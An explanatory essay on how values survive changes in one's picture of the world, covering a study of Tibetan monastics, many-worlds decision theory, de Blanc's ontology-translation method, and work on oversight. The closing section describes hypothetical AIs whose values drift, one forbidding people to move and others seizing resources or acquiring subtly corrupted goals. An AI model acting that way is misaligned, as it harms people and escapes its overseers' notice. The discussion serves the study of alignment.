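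They first asked 520 people how connected they felt to their future selves, from 0 for completely different to 100 for exactly the same. Averaged across their selves one week, one year and five years ahead, the Americans scored 78.7, the lay Tibetans 49.0 and the 60 monastics 6.1. All the monastics answered zero for five years ahead. On a scale from 1 to 7, belief in a core self that never changes averaged 5.45 among the Americans and 1.71 among the monastics. Ninety-five per cent of the monastics said they used the idea that there is no lasting self to cope with the thought of death.

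The researchers expected the monastics to fear the destruction of the self less than other people, but they feared it more. In a larger sample of 1,585 people, including 300 monastics, the monastics averaged 5.74 on a 1-to-7 scale of this fear, while every other group averaged between 3.04 and 3.63. Buddhist scholars who were asked how a good Buddhist should answer averaged 2.23. The monastics were not more afraid of death overall than most of the other groups, because the overall measure also covered concerns such as the effect on one's family.

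Nichols and colleagues also asked 1,181 people to imagine having six months to live and a single dose of medicine that would give them six more. They could instead give it to a stranger with the same disease. Among the monastics, 72.1 per cent would keep the dose even if it gave the stranger more than five extra years. So would 34.3 per cent of the Hindus, 31.2 per cent of the non-religious Americans and 25.7 per cent of the American Christians.

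The researchers suggest that the monastics still remember their past and imagine their future from the inside, as everyone does, and that this preserves their sense of self whatever they believe. This would not surprise some Buddhist philosophers, who hold that argument can remove a philosophical belief in the self but only long meditation can remove the instinctive one. None of the people in the study were long-term meditators. If the researchers' explanation is correct, the monastics are much like the people Wei Dai described, who learn a new picture of the world but go on valuing things through the old one.

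In *Grief and the inconsolation of philosophy*, Wilkinson (2023) asks whether Parfit's ideas can console people who face death or grief. He thinks the study raises serious doubts about this but needs repeating with other groups. He suggests that monastic life might make people anxious, for instance through regular meditation on dying, and points out that someone who cares little about a distant future self may still fear losing the next week of life. *Training the embodied self in its impermanence* looked at 38 people who did meditate, and found that their brains responded to pairings of death with the self in a way that suggested acceptance. This fits the idea that practice can bring an acceptance of death that doctrine can't, but a brain response doesn't show whether meditators would give away the medicine.

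### Caring about branches

Copying machines don't exist, but according to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s, everyone is dividing all the time. Wei Dai's 2012 post doesn't discuss the interpretation, but philosophers of physics had been arguing for years about how someone who believed it should make decisions. On this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch with its own version of the observer. Each branch has a weight, which is the squared size of its amplitude, and the weights add up to 1. Physicists ordinarily treat the weight of an outcome as its probability, which is called the Born rule. If all the outcomes happen, it is less clear how someone making a decision should treat the weights.

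Suppose a woman can choose between a sure 6 and a gamble that pays 10 in a branch of weight 0.9 and nothing in a branch of weight 0.1. If she goes by the weights, the gamble is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, and she takes it, as she would have before she heard of many-worlds. But she might reason that there will be two of her, equally real, and that she should care about them equally. The gamble is then worth (10 + 0) / 2 = 5, and she takes the 6.

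There may be no definite number of branches to count, even though counting seems fair. Branches form through decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings suppresses the interference between outcomes. *An Introduction to the Foundations and Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* (2026) explains that this suppression is only approximate, so there is no sharp criterion for when branching occurs or what counts as one branch. The number of branches depends on how finely we describe the world.

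Even if the number of branches is definite, counting them is inconsistent over time, an objection that Sebens and Carroll report in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014). Suppose that, a minute after the gamble, a machine in the winning branch makes another measurement, whose two outcomes matter to nobody. There are now three branches, and two of them contain a winner. The average rises to 20/3, or about 6.67, so the gamble now beats the sure 6, although nobody has won or lost anything more.

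The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that rational people must use the branches' weights when they choose. *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (Wallace, 2009) turned his argument into a rigorous proof. The argument starts with two branches of equal weight and two bets, one that pays in the first branch and one that pays in the second. If someone erases every record of which outcome occurred in which branch, both bets leave the universe in the same state, so a rational person has no reason to prefer either. For unequal weights, we can divide the 0.9 branch into nine branches of 0.1 each. That makes ten equal branches, nine of which pay 10, so the gamble is worth 9.

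The woman can accept this last step only if she doesn't mind how many branches there are, as long as everyone in them gets the same. Someone who thought nine happy people better than one would object, just as a villager might insist that every copy deserves a vote. In *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018), Mandolesi found the proof mostly correct as mathematics, with some problems that seemed fixable. He noted, however, that critics dispute its assumptions and have proposed other strategies that they consider reasonable.

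Adlam and Barandes (2026) argue for a more basic objection in *Against Many Worlds*, that no reasoning can turn the weights into probabilities unless it assumes some notion of probability at the start, because in many-worlds all the branches occur and nobody picks one. Similarly, if 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, the fraction of red marbles is 43 per cent, but there is no probability of red until someone picks a marble.

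Wallace would answer that his proof is about what a rational person prefers, and that ordinary decision theory does no better. Someone who thinks an apparently fair coin has a 99 per cent chance of landing heads breaks none of that theory's rules, and most philosophers assume that people should follow the chances they know. He also sees no special difficulty in caring about several future selves. Even without branching, he argues, a future self is mine only because of how it is related to me now, and each branch's future self is related to me in the same way.

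This defence shows that a believer in many-worlds can go on choosing as before. Whether she must is less clear, since the proof assumes that she doesn't care how many branches there are. The weights would not help the egoist or the villagers, because the people who walk out of a copying machine are all in the same branch, where anyone can count them.

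## How could values be carried into a new picture of the world?

De Blanc proposed describing each state of the new ontology in terms of the old one, then applying the old values to that description. He wrote the translation as a function φ from states of the new ontology, O₁, to states of the old one, O₀. If U is the old utility function, a new state s is worth U(φ(s)), so the new utility function is U∘φ. Several old states may resemble a new state equally well, so φ returns probabilities over the old states, and the new state is worth the average of their values, weighted by those probabilities.

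To find φ, de Blanc paired it with a rough inverse, φ⁻¹, which leads from old states to new ones. He wanted each model to be able to stand in for the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, the agent should be able to translate the present state with φ, predict the result in the old model, and translate that back with φ⁻¹. The answer should come as close as possible to the new model's own prediction, and the same should hold the other way round. The models should also agree about what the agent will see. If A₀ and A₁ are tables giving the probability of each observation in each state, A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀. (The paper's printed formula has an extra matrix in these two terms. This must be a slip, because matrices of those sizes cannot be multiplied.)

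### A corridor with an extra square

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Then it learns that there are five squares. De Blanc's program started from random values and made small improvements until it could find no more. Its answers differed between runs, and he published the best of ten.

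In that answer, the ends of the new corridor match the ends of the old one, the second square matches the old second, and the fourth matches the old third. The middle square has no counterpart, so φ maps it to the old second square with probability 0.503 and to the old third with probability 0.496. The table shows how this affects three goals, the first of which is de Blanc's own.

| Goal in the old corridor | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 |
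|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand at the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stand on the second square from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| The further right the better (0, 1, 2, 3) | 0 | 1 | 1.495 | 2 | 3 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over exactly. The goal of standing on the second square used to be all or nothing, but now the middle square has about half the full value. An agent with this goal would rather have the middle square for certain than an even chance of the second square, a preference its old values did not contain. An agent that used to value every step to the right equally now gains about half as much from each of the two middle steps as from the step at either end.

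One reader of the paper had a similar complaint. He imagined an agent that wants to reach one end of a line of ten positions, then learns that the line has a hundred. If φ matches each group of ten new positions with one old position, the value jumps at every tenth step and stays flat in between. Another reader replied that φ returns probabilities, so the value can rise gradually. In the corridor, the value does rise in the middle, though unevenly. The first reader thought an agent also needs preferences about how to extend its values, such as a preference for smooth or simple utility functions. His example was a robot that avoids risks with one resource and then discovers another. Its old values don't determine how cautious it should be with the new one.

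De Blanc observed that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers the original. In his figures, this holds for the end squares, but the middle square comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276 and is more likely to come back as either of its neighbours. So the translation loses the most where the new model contains something new.

Readers raised other doubts in the LessWrong discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*. One thought the choice of ontology involved so many hard philosophical problems that looking for specific algorithms was doomed, or at least highly premature. Another asked why de Blanc measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which adds up p × log(p/q) over the possible outcomes, where p is the true probability and q the approximate one. In the new corridor, moving right from the left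 end always leads to the second square. The route through the old model gives this a probability of 0.715, so the divergence is log(1/0.715), or about 0.34. Swapping p and q can change the result.

De Blanc always treats a model's own predictions as the true ones, so a translation gets an infinite penalty if it rules out something the model considers possible, but a finite one if it allows for something the model considers impossible. This asymmetry is sensible for judging predictions, but it is less clear why it should decide what an agent values.

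De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. He left open what to do if the agent's sensors change or if the two models use time steps of different lengths. The method also maps every new state to a mixture of old ones through φ, even when the new state resembles none of them. For example, an ontology in which there is only ever one "me" has no state for the world after I have been copied, but de Blanc's agent would still assign that world a utility and act on it.

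### Do our values already apply to the real world?

A commenter on Wei Dai's 2012 post thought that we already have the translation. The world produces our everyday picture of it through our senses and brains, and we then judge that picture. The whole process, from world to judgement, has the same form as U∘φ, except that nature supplies φ. On this view, new physics never makes our values meaningless. We learn from it in more detail how our judgements depend on the world, and we may dislike some of what we learn and want to improve those judgements.

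Wei Dai asked what this process was. He couldn't think of one that accepts every possible state of the world, as this one would have to. A brain forms pictures only of worlds that contain it, and leaves out most of those. The commenter answered that our inability to describe the process formally is a separate problem from whether our values can be interpreted in terms of new physics.

But the process also makes mistakes. Suppose a patient is paralysed during an operation but is awake and in pain. The surgeon pictures a peaceful sleeper and judges that all is well. If the actual process from world to judgement determined what the surgeon valued, nothing would be wrong. We would naturally say that the picture should have included the pain, so we need a process that always produces the correct picture. To specify that process, someone must decide which physical states count as pain. The commenter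 could leave this decision to the later stage, when we examine and improve our judgements, but it would be just as hard there.

### Rescuing heat

On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes a rule for that later stage. If X turns out to consist of Y, we should by default feel about Y as we felt about X. He calls this rescuing the utility function, by analogy with the principle that a new theory in astronomy must still imply that the Sun rises every morning.

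Yudkowsky imagines people who value warmth in the world for its own sake, much as we want our friends to be really happy. They learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles, but they feel no warmth when they picture particles bouncing about. Some conclude that heat doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replies that the heat is still there in the warm water. He thinks "there is really no such thing as heat" sounds like a claim about physics but expresses a demand about values, that we should care only about basic things. Our feelings respond to the picture of the world we were born with, so they don't respond to a diagram of particles. His imaginary people can't rewire their feelings, but they can make a habit of imagining warmth whenever they think of fast particles.

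The rule is less definite when one word covers two things. Suppose these people had also valued the heat of chilli peppers, and had thought it was the same as the heat of a fire. Yudkowsky allows that they could go on valuing both, or that learning that the two differ physically might change how they feel about peppers.

As with the loss of God, consistency alone doesn't decide the matter, because an agent that had lost all its feelings about warmth would be as consistent as one that valued the motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks people who are still confused won't find it sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. Even the "should" in his rule may need rescuing, because many people feel that rightness must be a basic property of the universe. He accepts that this is circular, because someone who had rescued the idea of "better" would still think it better to have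 done so.

Heat is an easy case because physicists found out what it consists of without first having to decide what matters. The rule applies only once we know what pain consists of, and it doesn't help us find out. Yudkowsky grants that the gap between mind and brain is larger than that between heat and motion. He also grants that we may not know in advance what some valued things will turn out to be, but he advises against panicking in the meantime.

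Another commenter on Wei Dai's post suspected that few adults revise their values at all. He suggested that children form their values and their picture of the world together, and that both become harder to change with age. Adults add new rules of thumb, while their children grow up with values that fit the new picture. This might explain how societies get through such changes, but the parents' values would be replaced more than translated. A critic replied that people who move away or change jobs soon come to care about a new circle of people, which suggests that adult values stay more flexible than the commenter suspected.

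### No translation, or too many?

Wei Dai feared that no translation would be principled enough for people who dislike moral arbitrariness. One commenter thought the problem was instead that too many translations would be acceptable. A great many would do if we required only that the coin-collecting robot still collect coins in ordinary houses. Further requirements would narrow the choice, but he saw no reason to expect them to rule out every translation, unless we insisted that only one be possible.

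Someone else in the discussion compared this to fractional calculus. We can differentiate a function once or twice, and mathematicians have found several ways to extend the idea to differentiating it half a time. The half-derivative of a constant is zero on one standard definition and varies with x on another, although both agree with ordinary calculus for whole numbers. Two translations of our values could likewise agree about every situation people have faced so far but disagree about copied minds.

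Everyday instructions can be just as ambiguous. A commenter on *Go west, young man!*, a LessWrong post about preferences in imperfect maps, considers what "travel west" means to someone who discovers that the Earth is round. If the aim is to cover as much westward distance as possible, a space station in a westward orbit would be ideal. If the aim is to have the most westerly longitude, the traveller should find the line where the mapmaker cut the globe and stand just to the east of it. If the aim is to reach a pot of gold a few miles west, the traveller should go there and stop. The traveller can't tell from the instruction which aim was meant, and so has to ask why anyone gave it.

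Asking why can also change the value. The post's example is someone brought up to believe that sick people deserve sympathy, who then learns that "disease" has no sharp definition. They could fall back on a general concern about harm, but *Go west, young man!* points out that this is a different principle, and that some people held the original as a moral rule in its own right. One commenter thought that such values were only being broken down into more basic parts. That may be true of someone whose sympathy always came from a concern about harm, but someone who held the original rule in its own right loses it by falling back on that concern.

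Wei Dai and his critic may both be right. If a hundred translations fit everything we have ever cared about, choosing one by tossing a coin is arbitrary in the way that troubles Wei Dai. Another commenter proposed that we keep asking why we care about something until we reach concepts with a clear physical counterpart, and use our other values to break any remaining ties. This works for the traveller who wants gold. It is less promising for pain, because most people object to pain in itself.

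Yudkowsky mentions letting one person look at the results and reject any that horrify them as another way to choose between methods of extrapolating people's values. He also gives the objection that an ancient Greek who saw that later people would think little of a glorious death in battle might have recoiled from the future we prefer.

### What if nothing matters?

One reader accepted nihilism only for strange cases. He called himself an old-fashioned humanist about people as they are now, and thought they could agree on ground rules even for hard questions such as euthanasia. But he thought that once minds could be copied, it would be meaningless to ask what we ought to do.

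The philosopher Guy Kahane, in *If Nothing Matters*, considers a nihilism without such limits, on which nothing is good or bad and nobody has a reason to do, want or feel anything. He retells a story about the philosopher R. M. Hare, whose young Swiss guest read Camus and despaired because nothing mattered. Hare told him that when we say something matters, we express our concern about it, and got him to admit that he was concerned about many things. Kahane thinks Hare may have been wrong about what "matters" means. If it means "matters objectively", and nothing does, the guest was right that nothing matters. But his despair still made no sense, because that fact wouldn't matter either.

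Kahane thinks this reasoning applies to other emotions besides despair. We normally feel emotions such as fear in response to things that seem bad, so someone who sincerely believed that nothing was good or bad would have little to respond to. He expects such a person's concerns to change dramatically, although some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel, have supposed that people would go on much as before. Kahane therefore argues that we should fear believing in nihilism rather than its truth. He thinks this gives us a reason to avoid the belief, much like Pascal's wager. If nihilism is true, we lose nothing by rejecting it, since nothing would count as a loss.

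His prediction depends on how closely people's concerns follow their beliefs about value. The LessWrong reader who recovered from two weeks of depression isn't clear evidence against it, because he concluded that he was simply built to care, which is closer to Hare's view than to nihilism. Failing to find a translation needn't lead to nihilism in Kahane's sense, since someone who can't say what pain is in terms of particles may still be certain that it is bad.

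### Keeping an AI's values stable

An early LessWrong post treated de Blanc's approach as sensible and described what could happen if it failed. Its example was an AI that is built to maximise pleasure over time and then learns about relativity. At about 87 per cent of the speed of light, an hour on a traveller's watch takes two hours by clocks on Earth. If the AI measures pleasure by clocks on Earth, it may send happy people travelling at very high speed to make each pleasure last longer. If it measures by each person's own watch up to a fixed date on Earth, it may forbid people to move, because a moving watch would record less time before that date.

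According to the post, an AI would be harmless if it could no longer understand the world, and very dangerous if its values had become completely alien. The worst case would be an AI whose new values resembled the old ones but contained many errors, because people would find the change hard to notice. Commenters thought the post was too optimistic about the supposedly harmless cases. An AI with almost no way to affect what it valued might still seize resources on the slightest chance that they would help. Parts of a broken system might also keep pursuing their own aims.

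The post assumed that designers would write down a utility function. Today's models acquire their values in training, but those values could still lose their meaning, even without new physics. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI systems change the world in which people specified the systems' values. Once millions of people use AI to write, for instance, honesty raises questions about authorship that hardly came up before. The paper concludes that the concepts themselves have changed. One could reply that honesty is the same concept applied to new cases, as it was when people began to use the telephone. Either way, someone has to decide how honesty applies to writing done with AI.

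Other recent work deals with an AI and a human who describe the same events using different concepts. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume that a person values an event by multiplying the strength of each of its features by a fixed weight and adding up the results. In one example, a child called Alice rates stories. She gives 1 to a story with one unit of non-linear storytelling and one of moral lessons, and 4 to a story with three units of non-linear storytelling and two of moral lessons. If n is the weight for non-linear storytelling and m the weight for moral lessons, then n + m = 1 and 3n + 2m = 4, so n = 2 and m = −1, which means that Alice likes non-linear storytelling and dislikes moral lessons.

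Lang and Forré define a linear ontology translation as a matrix that turns the AI's feature strengths into the person's for every possible course of events. Translating events this way and then applying the person's weights is U∘φ again, with a matrix in place of the probabilities. They prove that if such a matrix exists and also translates the person's beliefs about what the person observes, the AI's features can represent the person's values. If the feedback is also varied enough, it determines those values, even though nobody has written down the person's concepts. Otherwise, several sets of values fit the feedback. For example, if someone judging computer code never notices security holes, their ratings are compatible with liking security holes.

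The proofs assume that the translation is exact and the values are linear. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of a large AI model might translate into human concepts in this way, but they leave this for others to test. They also assume that each human concept has a definite strength in every possible course of events, whether or not the person could work it out. Wei Dai doubted this, because there may be no fact about how many people a merged mind contains.

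Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a condition under which a concept is guaranteed to have a translation. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two parts of the world. Each explains the connection between the parts by a hidden variable, or latent. Once they know its value, learning about one part doesn't help them predict the other. If Alice doesn't know which latent Bob uses, she can be sure of calculating hers from his if and only if she could also work hers out from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell call such a latent natural.

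Whatever explains the connection between the two parts must include anything that each part reveals on its own, so Bob's latent has to contain it. Bob could use either part as his latent, because a complete description of one part accounts for what it has in common with the other. Bob's latent is therefore sure to contain Alice's only if she can recover hers from each part.

Their main example is the temperature of a gas. Measuring any sizeable portion of the gas gives almost the same temperature, and once we know it, the details of one portion tell us almost nothing about a distant one. This would explain why heat is so easy to rescue. De Blanc's agent, which wanted to keep a region at a particular temperature, could lose atoms from its ontology and still calculate the temperature from whatever replaced them, provided the new theory explained the same observations. A latent that is only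 nearly natural still has a nearly exact translation.

But natural latents don't always exist, and the theorem applies only where the old and new models make the same predictions. It also doesn't establish whether an agent that can still calculate a quantity will go on valuing it. Pain is less obviously a natural latent than temperature is. A patient's face and words may both show how much something hurts, but a stoical patient may show little in either, so neither is a reliable guide on its own. Measurements from two parts of the brain might be more reliable, but someone would first have to know which measurements were of pain.
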